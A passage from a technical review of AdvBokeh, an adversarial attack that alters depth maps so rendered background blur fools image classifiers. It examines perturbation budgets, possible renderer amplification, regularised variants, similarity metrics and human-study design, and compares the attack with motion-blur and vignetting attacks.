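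The sharp-image scores are identical in both versions, so the gap between the two natural-blur baselines comes from the renderers. In the first version, Huang and colleagues also tested two other renderers, PyNET and DMSHN. PyNET's images lowered accuracy by 50.3 points on average and DMSHN's by 36.9, although the team judged their blur less obvious than DebsNet's. If weaker blur lowers accuracy more, some of the loss probably comes from rendering faults. Losses ranged from 7 to 50 points across the four renderers, so these experiments do not establish how much ordinary bokeh lowers a classifier's accuracy.

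The same caution applies to the first version's comparison with two attacks that recolour the image. ResNet50's accuracy was 0.123 under ColorFool, 0.124 under ACE and 0.015 under gda. But gda's renderer had already lowered accuracy by 28.5 points, and the recolouring attacks used no such renderer.

Near-total success is normal for a white-box attack on undefended networks when the attacker can adjust every pixel separately. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, compared several kinds of access to the same picture. They drew three-dimensional objects with a differentiable renderer and attacked either the finished pixels or the physical quantities behind them, limiting every pixel change to 18 brightness levels:

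| What the attacker changes | Success against AlexNet | Success against ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the finished image | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface direction at each pixel | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |

A depth map, like a map of surface directions, has a separate value for each pixel, and that value mostly affects that pixel. An attacker can therefore adjust pixels largely independently, whereas a change in the lighting or the material alters many pixels at once. A high success rate from changing the depth map would be unsurprising if the attacker were allowed to make large changes.

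### A budget smaller than one step of an 8-bit map

gda can make only very small changes to the depth map. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first version may change each depth value by at most 0.0005, and the final version by at most 0.0003. An ordinary 8-bit image file can store 256 different depth values, spaced 0.0039 apart, so these limits are about an eighth and a thirteenth of one step.

If the scale covered 10 metres evenly, a change of 0.0003 would move part of the scene by 3 mm. For the 50 mm lens at f/1.8 in the earlier example, a 3 mm shift in a point 4 m away changes the width of its 2.2-pixel disk by less than 0.002 pixels.

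The direct mixture in DebsNet gives a similarly small answer. The pixel with values of 200 and 120 has a brightness of 140 at a depth of 0.25. Raising the depth by the full budget of 0.0005 gives

$$0.2505 \times 200 + 0.7495 \times 120 = 140.04$$

The pixel changes by 0.04 grey levels, or by about 0.2 at most with DebsNet's contrast curve. Rounding to whole pixel values would usually erase either change. Goodfellow and colleagues' panda attack changed every pixel by about one level.

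Huang and colleagues present the attack as a way to study how vulnerable networks are to real-world depth variations, which is hard to reconcile with such small changes. A depth map estimated from a single photograph almost certainly contains errors much larger than 0.03% of the depth range, yet ResNet50 still correctly classified 86.4% of the pictures that CoCNet, the final version's renderer, made from such maps. Estimation errors are not chosen to fool the network, so this does not rule out a physical effect. But for the attack to work physically, an optimised change of a few millimetres would need to have an extraordinary effect on real blur.

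### Does the renderer amplify the change?

More likely, the neural network in the renderer amplifies the change, turning a tiny pattern in the depth map into a much larger one in the picture. If so, the attack may exploit the renderer more than the optics it imitates. This is an inference from the size of the budgets, since neither version of AdvBokeh measures the amplification.

The network would need to change the mixing weights only slightly to outweigh the direct effect of the depth change. For the same pixel at depth 0.25, raising the weight on the blurred copy by 0.01 adds 0.9 levels, more than 20 times that direct effect. CoCNet has no direct mixture, so the whole attack must work through the network that predicts its kernels and weights.

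One published measurement might confirm the amplification. In the final version, the gda pictures made against ResNet50 have a PSNR of 26.56 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel difference of 12 levels. However, Huang and colleagues say in their text that they compared the attacked pictures with the naturally blurred ones, but in their table caption that they compared them with the sharp photographs. If the text is right, a depth change equivalent to at most 0.08 on a scale of 255 changed the typical pixel by 12 levels, an amplification of more than 150 times. If the caption is right, the 12 levels include all the ordinary blur and reveal little about the attack.

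The first version does not settle this. Its table gives natural blur a PSNR of 20.9719, an SSIM of 0.7388 and an LPIPS of 0.2213, exactly the scores of one DebsNet variant in the earlier comparison with real EBB! photographs. These scores were probably not measured on the 1,000 test images, so their difference from the attacked pictures' scores does not measure what the attack changed.

Amplification on this scale is not something that every image-processing network does. Research on image restoration measures it as gain, the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) proves that some networks must have a high gain. The theorem covers tasks in which the input does not fully determine the right answer, such as enlarging a small photograph, and networks that always return the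 same output for the same input. For these, the largest gain K satisfies

$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

where m₁ and m₂ are constants of the task. W is the statistical distance between the network's pairs of input and output and the true pairs of input and photograph. The more closely the outputs resemble real photographs that fit their inputs, the smaller W is and the larger the gain has to be.

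The paper also demonstrates an attack that, like AdvBokeh, reaches a classifier through such a network. The attack altered 1,000 tiny, noisy images of faces by at most 16 levels per pixel, and the restoration network GFPGAN then enlarged them. The changes were barely visible in the small images, but make-up and jewellery appeared in the enlarged ones. The share of faces that a separate classifier labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%.

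This is weaker support for amplification in AdvBokeh than it first appears. A sharp photograph and a depth map nearly determine the blurred picture, so the theorem may require only a modest gain. The same attack also barely changed the output of the paper's second network, which was trained using only average pixel error. DebsNet was trained the same way, and CoCNet was trained using pixel error plus a measure of local structure.

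More recent measurements also vary. In *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026), the baseline restoration model had a mean gain of 0.52 under attack and a maximum of 1.74, so it usually shrank the attacker's changes. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) found large output errors in two standard noise-removal networks, Restormer and DnCNN, and almost none in a network built so that it cannot enlarge a change. CoCNet and DebsNet therefore need to be measured to find out whether they strongly amplify changes. A gain of 150 would be far above the baseline model's maximum.

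The classifier's sensitivity is a rival explanation. Undefended networks can fail after very small changes, so a shift of 0.04 levels in thousands of well-chosen pixels might conceivably be enough. Other attacks used larger changes. For example, the surface-direction attack by Zeng and colleagues on AlexNet changed the colour of a typical pixel by about 2.8 levels, but they did not search for the smallest change that would work, so a smaller one might have been enough.

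The result could arguably still be called blur even if the renderer does amplify. CoCNet can alter the picture only by adding filtered copies of the photograph, and DebsNet only by mixing the photograph with a version blurred by a disk. Neither can paint in an arbitrary pattern, so a large change in the weights might still look like a plausible change of focus. This argument is stronger for CoCNet's coarse copies, which vary slowly across the picture, than for its weights, which it sets separately at every pixel, because Guo and colleagues' motion blur looked like noise when every pixel had its own kernel.

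### Tests that would decide between renderer and optics

An attack computed on a neural network that imitates a device can depend on peculiarities of the network, even when the network's pictures look right. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) attacked the chip that turns a camera's raw sensor readings into a colour picture. The chip provides no gradients, so they trained a network to imitate it and computed the attack on the network. The two produced very similar pictures, but the attack often had a low success rate on the real chip. It worked much better after they trained the network further on attacked images and the chip's output for them, and it eventually fooled a chosen chip 92% of the time. AdvBokeh has no equivalent check, because the classifier only receives pictures from the same renderer that supplied the gradients.

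Some attacks survive a change of renderer. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) altered the surfaces of objects in simulated houses to mislead software agents that explore the rooms and answer questions. With a neural renderer, the attack cut one agent's answer accuracy from 50.2% to 6.2% on the shortest tasks. The attack still worked, but less well, when the simulator's conventional renderer drew the same altered scenes. However, it was allowed to change pixels by up to 32 levels, so it could lose much more of its strength than AdvBokeh's budgets allow and still work.

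The most direct test would use an analytic renderer, which calculates blur from a formula without a trained network. Dr.Bokeh, by Sheng and colleagues, would be suitable. A researcher could use it to render pictures from the depth maps that gda produced on CoCNet or DebsNet and from the unaltered maps, then compare the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. If accuracy were about equal, the attack would depend on the trained renderer. If accuracy again fell sharply on the altered set, the optical explanation would gain a lot of support.

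Running gda on Dr.Bokeh itself would instead show how large a depth change has to be before correctly computed blur fools the classifier. The budget could then be stated in physical units, which matters because 3 mm and half a metre are very different changes to someone arranging a real scene. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, 2018) took the same approach to lighting and shape, using an analytic renderer and limiting the physical parameters instead of the pixels.

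A simpler test with DebsNet is to hold the mixing weights at their original values and change the depth map only where it enters the mixture directly. If accuracy then stays near the natural-blur baseline of 0.638, the rest of the drop comes from the network that predicts the weights.

Rounding the depth map to 8 bits is another option, but it needs care. If the original map already has 8-bit values, rounding the attacked map restores the original and removes the attack. If the original has finer values, about 13% of them could cross a rounding boundary at a budget of 0.0005, and about 8% at 0.0003. Each of those would change by a full step of 0.0039, far more than the budget allows. The researcher should therefore round the original map first and restrict the attack to whole steps. Rounding to 16 bits would not interfere much, since a change of 0.0003 covers about 20 steps.

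*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) applies such a check to finished images. Its attacks make such small changes that rounding to whole pixel values can weaken them, so it counts an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. Where necessary, it repairs the attack by changing one pixel at a time, and this repair never failed. For AdvBokeh, rounding the picture matters more in practice than rounding the depth map, because an ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, while an attacker who submits one never has to store the depth map.

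## How is the gradient regularised, and does the blur stay realistic?

The plain attack, gda, changes each depth value regardless of its neighbours or what the camera has focused on. The altered map can place two adjacent points of one wall at different distances, or put ripples across a face that should be sharp. Huang and colleagues therefore add rules taken from photography, which they call regularising the gradient. The first version of AdvBokeh (2021) has a depth-weighted variant, dp-gda, and a smoothed one, sm-gda. The final version (2023) keeps sm-gda and replaces dp-gda with bg-gda, which alters only the background.

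### Three restrictions on the depth change

All three variants start from a change δ to the depth map D. Near objects have values close to 1 in D, and distant objects have values close to 0.

In dp-gda, Huang and colleagues multiply the change by 1 − D:

$$D^{*} = D + \delta \odot (1 - D)$$

The change shrinks to almost nothing in the foreground and stays almost full size in the background. The photographic reason is that the subject of a bokeh picture should stay clear, and viewers look at it first.

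In bg-gda, Huang and colleagues use an on-off mask B instead of a sliding weight. They obtain it by applying a threshold to the depth map:

$$D^{*} = D + \delta \odot B$$

B is 1 in the background and 0 elsewhere, so the subject's depth doesn't change. The reason is the same as for dp-gda.

In sm-gda, a smoothing function S replaces each change with an average over its neighbours, in a window of width l:

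$$D^{*} = D + S(\delta, l)$$

Most surfaces are continuous, so the blur on them should vary gradually. S preserves the jump in depth at an object's outline because it smooths the change, not the depth map itself.

The table shows the three rules applied to five neighbouring pixels, running from the subject into the background. Changes are given in ten-thousandths of the depth scale. The threshold for bg-gda is 0.5. Here sm-gda averages each pixel with its immediate neighbours in the row, but the real attack uses a two-dimensional window.

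| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| gda | +6 | −6 | +6 | +6 | −6 |
| dp-gda | +0.6 | −1.2 | +3.6 | +4.8 | −5.4 |
| bg-gda | 0 | 0 | +6 | +6 | −6 |
| sm-gda | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

Smoothing cuts the largest difference between neighbouring pixels from 12 to 2, but also cuts the largest change from 6 to 2. An attacker who wants changes of the original size has to start with three times the budget. Smoothing also spreads changes across the subject's outline, so pixel 2, which belongs to the subject, now changes with the background.

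In practice dp-gda may behave much like a mask, because DebsNet's contrast curve pushes most depths toward 0 or 1. If the attack uses the depth map after that step, the weight is 0.01 at an original depth of 0.9 and 0.98 at an original depth of 0.5.

Keeping the subject's depth fixed doesn't guarantee that the subject's pixels stay the same. CoCNet predicts its kernels and weights with a network that uses instance normalisation, which rescales each layer's values by their average and spread over the whole picture. A change in background depth shifts those averages, which changes every pixel, including the subject's. The change may be negligible, but the final version reports similarity only for whole pictures. Measuring the pixel change inside the subject would show whether bg-gda changes only the background.

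### Smoothing the change or smoothing the gradient

Huang and colleagues describe sm-gda in two ways that are not equivalent. Their formula smooths the change δ, as in the table, but in their text the attack adjusts each gradient value according to its neighbours before taking any step.

The difference matters because projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose three neighbouring depth values have gradients of 5, −1 and 4. The plain attack moves the middle value down. If the attack averages the gradients first, the middle gradient becomes 2.7 and the value moves up. Neighbours then tend to move together, but each still moves by a full step, so their changes can differ by two full steps where the sign flips.

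Smoothing the gradient has a precedent in attacks on pixels. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, describe an earlier method called TI-BIM, which convolves the gradient with a uniform, linear or Gaussian kernel W before taking the sign:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\text{sign}(W * \nabla_x J)\right)$$

S is the set of allowed changes, as in the earlier formula for projected gradient descent. Shifting an image shifts its gradient by about the same amount, so the convolution approximates an attack on many slightly shifted copies at once. TI-BIM was designed to fool classifiers that the attacker had not seen, not to make the image look natural.

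"Gradient regularisation" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning. A defender can train a classifier with a penalty on the size of its input gradient:

$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \,\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

The factor λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training adjusts the parameters θ so that small changes to the image affect the loss less. AdvBokeh leaves the classifier unchanged, and its regularisation restricts the attacker's changes.

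### Unequal budgets and nearly equal results

The final version gives each variant a different perturbation budget: 0.0003 for gda, 0.008 for sm-gda and 0.0006 for bg-gda. Compared with the plain attack, the smoothed attack has almost 27 times the budget and the background attack has twice the budget. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for accuracy after each attack and the PSNR of the attacked pictures.

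| Classifier (final version) | Accuracy: gda | sm-gda | bg-gda | PSNR: gda | sm-gda | bg-gda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 26.560 | 26.597 | 26.505 |
| VGG | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 26.482 | 26.556 | 26.378 |
| DenseNet | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 26.547 | 26.582 | 26.472 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 26.550 | 26.573 | 26.484 |

These differences are very small. On ResNet50, smoothing raises the PSNR by 0.037 decibels, equivalent to lowering the typical pixel difference from 11.98 to 11.93 brightness levels. The largest gain from smoothing, on VGG, is a tenth of a level, and no viewer could see either change. Of the 1,000 images, sm-gda leaves between 3 and 14 more correctly classified than gda does, and bg-gda leaves between 4 and 10 fewer.

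Researchers can reasonably choose unequal budgets to make the attacks about equally strong before comparing the pictures, and Huang and colleagues say they compared similarity at a similar drop in accuracy. But the drops are not exactly equal. For all four classifiers, bg-gda is the strongest attack and has the lowest PSNR, gda is in the middle, and sm-gda is the weakest and has the highest PSNR. A single attack run at three slightly different strengths could produce the same ordering. To show that a restriction helps, the researchers would need to run each variant at many budgets and compare similarity at equal accuracy.

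Two claims in the final version do not match its own results. Huang and colleagues write that sm-gda attacks better than gda, but every classifier is more accurate under sm-gda, so it is the weaker attack. They also write that sm-gda always gives more similar pictures. PSNR and LPIPS support this on all four classifiers, but SSIM is slightly lower for sm-gda on ResNet50 (0.8842 against 0.8846) and MobileNetV2 (0.8846 against 0.8847).

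In the first version, gda and dp-gda both have a budget of 0.0005, and their results are nearly identical. Even when Huang and colleagues tested the pictures made against VGG, DenseNet and MobileNetV2 on other classifiers, accuracy under the two attacks never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. Depth weighting therefore barely weakens the attack, which suggests that most of the plain attack's effect comes from background depth. It also doesn't measurably improve picture quality.

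The sm-gda budget in the first version is 0.04, 80 times that of gda. Part of this increase only makes up for averaging shrinking the depth change. The rest could mean that gda depends on fine patterns in the depth map that the renderer amplifies, because averaging removes those patterns. Reporting the size of the depth change left after smoothing would help separate the two explanations.

The larger budgets also make sm-gda slightly easier to interpret physically. A change of 0.008 is about two steps of an 8-bit depth map, so it could survive being saved in an ordinary image file. If the scale covers 10 metres evenly, this is 8 cm. For the 50 mm lens at f/1.8 in the earlier example, moving a point from 4 m to 4.08 m widens its 2.2-pixel disk by 0.04 pixels. The first version's limit of 0.04 corresponds to 40 cm, which widens the disk by 0.2 pixels. Either change would barely alter the blur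 from a real lens, so smoothing makes the depth map more plausible, but optics still seems unlikely to explain why the attack succeeds.

### What the similarity measures reward

Both versions judge their pictures by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which all compare a picture with a reference picture. PSNR depends only on the root-mean-square pixel error, RMSE:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

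SSIM compares small patches x and y of the two pictures by their mean brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σ_xy:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by very small numbers. They are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images.

If a fine texture alternates between brightness levels of 120 and 136, strong blur flattens it to a uniform 128, changing every pixel by 8 levels. Brightening the original texture by 8 levels changes every pixel by the same amount. PSNR is therefore 30.1 decibels in both cases, although the blur destroys the texture and the brightening leaves it intact. SSIM is 0.48 for the blurred texture and 0.998 for the brightened one.

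PSNR is thus lenient toward blur. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, uses blur as its standard example of a large visible change with a small pixel error. The paper tests LPIPS against a large collection of human judgements, and the metric detects lost texture better than PSNR does. But LPIPS often extracts its features with an ImageNet classifier such as AlexNet, which is similar to the classifiers under attack. An adversarial change might therefore shift those features and raise LPIPS without being visible to people.

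How well PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure the realism of bokeh depends on the reference image. If the reference is the all-in-focus image, real bokeh also scores badly. Seizinger and colleagues compared the sharp photographs in their 2026 competition with real wide-aperture photographs of the same scenes, and found a PSNR of 20.7, an SSIM of 0.70 and an LPIPS of 0.39. An attack could improve its scores against this reference by blurring less.

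Comparing the attacked image with the same picture under ordinary rendered blur isolates what the attack added, but the measures still don't show whether that addition looks like an optical effect. Moving the focal plane from a face to the wall behind it would score very poorly even though the result would look like a normal photograph, while a faint speckle on a smooth background would score well despite looking wrong.

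The final version's text and table caption conflict, so it is unclear which of these references it used. The ResNet50 results for gda (PSNR 26.6, LPIPS 0.031) are much closer to the reference than real bokeh was to sharp photographs in the competition. This makes a comparison with rendered blur more likely, but CoCNet may produce only mild blur on these images. A score for the unattacked blur against the sharp photographs would show which reference was used, but the table leaves that entry empty.

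Measures that need no reference avoid this problem, but they can penalise blur that a photographer intended. BRISQUE scores a single picture from the statistics of its local contrast, usually from 0 to 100, where lower is better. According to MathWorks's documentation, the score comes from a model fitted to human ratings of images with known distortions, including compression, noise and blur. Because blur is one of those distortions, a deliberately blurred background can make the score worse. NIQE needs no human ratings. It measures how far a picture's statistics lie from those of the sharper patches in a collection of undistorted photographs, so a soft background also counts as a departure. AdvBokeh uses neither measure, and neither could check whether the blur grows with distance from the focal plane, because they don't use the depth of the scene.

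### The comparison with ColorFool and ACE

The first version also compares AdvBokeh with two attacks that recolour the image. ColorFool divides the picture into regions and adds one random colour shift to each. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues designed it never to recolour people and to keep sky, water and vegetation within natural ranges, but a wall or a curtain may take any colour. ColorFool doesn't use gradients. It tries stronger and stronger shifts until the classifier fails, so the pictures hardest to attack end up with the strongest colours. ACE uses gradients and passes the colours of the whole picture through an adjustable curve made of straight pieces. According to *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), it tunes the pieces to fool the classifier while keeping them close to the setting that leaves the image unchanged.

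AdvBokeh has the best PSNR, at about 20.7 decibels, against 17.3 for ColorFool and 16.1 for ACE. These figures correspond to typical pixel differences of 24, 35 and 40 brightness levels. But ColorFool and ACE, which both recolour the image, score better than AdvBokeh on SSIM and LPIPS. Huang and colleagues write that AdvBokeh's pictures are more similar to the originals, which is true only by PSNR.

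The texture example would lead us to expect this split. ColorFool works in a colour space that separates lightness from colour, and changes only the colour. A uniform shift across a region produces a large pixel error but leaves edges and texture in place, so it lowers PSNR but not SSIM. Blur produces a smaller pixel error but removes the texture. The two measures respond to different kinds of change, and neither shows which picture looks more like an untouched photograph. AdvBokeh's PSNR of 20.7 is the same as the value Seizinger and colleagues measured between sharp and wide-aperture photographs. The scenes are different, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it shows that strong bokeh alone can produce a score this low. Huang and colleagues themselves call the measures only a rough guide.

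The final version drops the numbers and makes the comparison with a single figure of example pictures, in which the recoloured images look plainly unnatural. This is weak evidence because chosen examples may not be typical. When Fazlija and colleagues generated pictures with two other recolouring attacks, cAdv and Natural Color Fool, the changes were more obvious than in the samples from the original papers. They suggest that the original researchers may have selected favourable samples, or that the attacks had to make larger changes because Fazlija and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples.

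### What people notice

Automatic quality scores can be badly wrong, at least for recoloured images. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) scored its attack with NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate an image. The technical score was only 0.094 below that of clean images, which the paper took as a sign that the attack preserved image quality. Fazlija and colleagues later showed people images from the same attack, and they rated it the most noticeable of six attacks.

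Participants rated each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The table's last column combines eight automatic quality measures into one score, where higher is supposed to be better.

| Attack | Method | Share of attacks that succeeded | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real images | Combined automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 21 |
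| cAdv | Recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 31 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 21 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 17 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 11 |

The attack that people found most obvious scored best on the automatic measures. The attack that people found least obvious, AdvPP, rarely fooled the classifier. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures that use a reference image, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, with the human rating of each picture. TOPIQ did best overall, but its rank correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the Natural Color Fool attack, the best measure was PSNR, with a correlation of only 0.15.

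The three recolouring attacks received low ratings, so ColorFool and ACE would plausibly look unnatural too, as Huang and colleagues argue. But those ratings are not evidence that adversarial bokeh looks natural.

Researchers who render ordinary bokeh have relied on human judges for years. *AIM 2020 Challenge on Rendering Realistic Bokeh* (2020) found that PSNR and SSIM missed many aspects of picture quality. The competition's organisers ranked the final entries by asking people to compare each result with the original Canon photograph. AdvBokeh, which appeared a year later, trained its renderers on the competition's dataset.

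According to Seizinger and colleagues, the expert panel in the 2026 competition also described what makes bokeh convincing. The subject must stay critically sharp, down to details such as hair. Out-of-focus lights should have well-defined shapes and accurate colours, sharpness should fall off gradually where the foreground runs into the background, and the picture should be free of ghosting and blocky patches. bg-gda is meant to keep the subject sharp, and sm-gda to make the falloff gradual. But no restriction on the depth map can repair faults in the renderer. CoCNet handles small lights poorly, and DebsNet's mixture of a sharp and a heavily blurred copy is close to what the experts would call ghosting. The panel marked down one entry for a related fault, because it appeared to lay two misaligned blur patterns on top of each other.

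The automatic and expert rankings of all ten entries, including two baselines, have a correlation of about 0.75, because clear failures rank low in both. Seizinger and colleagues conclude that the rankings agree only weakly, which understates this overall agreement. Among the five entries with the best automatic scores, the correlation is −0.6, but the experts rated those five very closely, between 7.37 and 7.58 out of 10. The PSNR values of the five span 0.54 decibels. The three AdvBokeh variants differ by at most 0.18 decibels on any classifier, so PSNR provides no basis for calling one of them more realistic.

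No published study appears to have tested adversarial bokeh on viewers, and neither version of AdvBokeh includes such a test. More broadly, the survey *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) found too few human evaluations of attacks that are not limited to small pixel changes.

A small user study would be a start on testing whether the blur looks realistic, but the choice of statistics matters. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates natural damage to traffic signs, asked 32 people to rate the realism of real signs and three kinds of attacked signs on a five-point scale. The damaged signs scored close to the real ones, and a statistical test found highly significant differences among the four groups. That test shows that people could tell at least some of the groups apart, but it doesn't show that the damaged signs pass for real ones.

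Showing that two sets of pictures look equally real requires an equivalence test. Fazlija and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.2 points on their scale and test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. An attack fails if there is too little data to rule this out, whereas in an ordinary significance test a small sample makes it easier to report "no difference". Each participant rates 50 real and 50 attacked pictures, mixed with attention checks. Fifty participants are enough, which costs about £215 per attack.

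A language model that accepts images is a cheaper way to screen pictures. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, rated nearly 3,000 pictures for about $5. It rated 95% of the Natural Color Fool pictures negatively but only 29% of the AdvPP pictures, even though people did notice those on average. It could therefore reject an obviously bad attack but not confirm that an attack is good, though newer models may do better.

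A test for bokeh would need one more group than these studies had, with viewers rating real wide-aperture photographs, pictures with ordinary rendered blur and pictures with attacked blur. A gap in ratings between the first two groups would be due to the renderer, and any further gap for the third would be due to the attack. The 1,000 images on which Huang and colleagues ran AdvBokeh would suit this test poorly. Fazlija and colleagues rejected that dataset for their study because some of its images have watermarks, coloured borders or artificial backgrounds. Viewers may think such images are manipulated even before an attack, which would lower the ratings of the real pictures and make the attacked ones seem more convincing than they are.

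## How do attacks through motion blur, vignetting and other lens effects compare?

An attacker who tunes a depth map can set a separate value at every pixel. Motion-blur and vignetting attacks also come in versions that tune only a handful of values, so we can see how much weaker an attack becomes when it stays closer to a real camera. The two most useful examples are ABBA, a motion-blur attack by Guo and colleagues (2020), and AVA, a vignetting attack by Tian and colleagues (2021). Both teams used the same DEV images as AdvBokeh and made white-box attacks on undefended classifiers dating from 2015 to 2019.

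### Motion blur with a kernel for every pixel

The least restricted form of ABBA gives each pixel p its own kernel of weights on nearby pixels q. The attacker searches for the set of kernels K that maximises the loss:

$$\max_{K}\; J\Big(\Big\{\sum_{q} k_{pq} X_q\Big\},\, y\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|k_p\|_0 \le \epsilon,\;\; \max_q k_{pq} = k_{pp},\;\; \sum_q k_{pq} = 1$$

‖k_p‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights in a kernel, and Guo and colleagues allowed at most 15. The middle condition prevents any neighbour from having more weight than the pixel itself. Every kernel starts with a weight of 1 on its own pixel, which leaves the picture unchanged. The attack then takes up to ten gradient steps, stopping early if the classifier misclassifies the picture.

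Suppose a pixel has the value 100, with one neighbour at 180, one at 20 and the rest at 100. The kernel can give a neighbour a weight of at most one half, so it can raise the pixel to 140 using the bright neighbour or lower it to 60 using the dark one. The next pixel can be shifted in the opposite direction, so an attack that only averages pixels can produce something that looks like noise.

This form, which gives each pixel its own blur kernel, fooled the classifier Inception v3 on 89.2% of the images. MI-FGSM, a noise attack that follows the gradient with momentum, reached 97.8% in the same experiment. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, Inception v3's usual input, the blur attack tunes about 1.25 million values, almost five times the number in the colour picture itself. Each of the 89,401 kernels has 14 weights that can vary freely and a fifteenth that makes the sum equal one. Most of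 these values help the attacker less than a pixel value would, because many different kernels produce the same pixel and no kernel can change an area of uniform colour.

### One kernel for the object and one for the background

To make the result look like motion, Guo and colleagues use a network called PoolNet to find the salient object, the one that stands out most in the picture. Its output is a mask S, which is 1 on the object and 0 on the background. The attack shifts the two regions in N small steps, like a series of frames taken during one exposure, and adds up the shifted copies:

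$$X_{adv,p} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_{p,i}\,\Big[\,T\big(X \odot S,\; \tfrac{i}{N}\theta_o\big)_p + T\big(X \odot (1-S),\; \tfrac{i}{N}\theta_b\big)_p\Big]$$

T is the shift, and θ_o and θ_b are the total movements of the object and the background. All pixels in a region must now share one kernel, and neither region may move by more than 40% of the picture's width or height. With 15 copies, the attacker tunes 14 free weights, a horizontal movement and a vertical movement for each region, or 32 values in all.

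Each weight is the share of the exposure time that the object spends at one position, so an object moving at constant speed has 15 equal weights. To produce unequal weights, the object would have to speed up and slow down in a prescribed way within a single exposure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned kernels may not exist in the real world.

The formula as printed also gives wrong pixel values at the object's outline. If an object with a value of 150 moves over a background of 100, the two values add up to 250 in that copy, whereas a real object would hide the background and leave 150. The formula also leaves a black gap on the side the object has moved away from. These errors disappear only when both regions move together.

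The table gives the white-box results for the versions of ABBA and for ordinary blur that nobody tuned against the classifier.

| Blur | Values tuned | Success against Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA, a free kernel at every pixel | about 1.25 million | 89.2% |
| ABBA, separate object and background | 32 | 65.6% |
| ABBA, one kernel and movement for the whole picture | 16 | 62.4% |
| ABBA, background only | 16 | 30.9% |
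| ABBA, object only | 16 | 21.0% |
| Gaussian blur, whole picture | 0 | 34.7% |
| Defocus blur, whole picture | 0 | 30.0% |
| Defocus blur, background only | 0 | 16.9% |
| Defocus blur, object only | 0 | 10.0% |

Reducing the number of tuned values from 1.25 million to 32 lowers the attack's success rate by 23.6 percentage points. Halving the 32 lowers it by only another 3.2 points, and the outline fault may account for part of that drop, because the version with a single movement does not have it. With so few values, how much of the picture the attack blurs matters far more than how many values it tunes. Three versions tune 16 values each, and their success rates range from 21.0% to 62.4%.

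Diagonal movement, at about 45 degrees, worked best. One likely reason is that the budget limits horizontal and vertical movement separately, so a diagonal path can be 1.41 times as long as a horizontal one.

### Plain defocus as a baseline

The 30.0% figure for defocus comes from applying a disk kernel of size 15 to the whole picture. This is heavy blur, since the 50 mm lens in the earlier example spreads a background point over at most about 6 pixels at Inception v3's input size. A bokeh photograph also keeps its subject sharp, so the background-only figure of 16.9% is the closer comparison with AdvBokeh, though it too comes from a disk about two and a half times as wide as this lens could produce.

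The two attacks use different kinds of blur, so the gap between 30.0% and 65.6% can't be attributed to tuning alone. The disk covers 5% of the picture's width, while ABBA can drag the object across as much as 40% of it. A fair baseline would be untuned motion blur of the same length, which the comparison with other attacks does not include.

### Vignetting with four numbers

Vignetting multiplies each pixel by a factor, usually below 1, instead of averaging it with its neighbours. Tian and colleagues take their physical model from earlier work on camera calibration by Kang and Weiss. The picture with vignetting is the original I times a matrix V, which has three parts:

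$$\hat{I} = I \odot V, \qquad V = A \odot G \odot T$$

The illumination factor A describes how light weakens when it reaches the sensor at an angle:

$$A = \frac{1}{\big(1 + (R/f)^2\big)^2}$$

R is a pixel's distance from the centre of the picture and f is the focal length. On a 36 by 24 mm sensor, the corners are 21.6 mm from the centre. A corner receives 71% of the light that the centre receives with a 50 mm lens, and 30% with a 24 mm wide-angle lens.

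The geometric factor accounts for light that parts of the lens block on its way in. It falls in a straight line from the centre, at a rate α:

$$G = 1 - \alpha R$$

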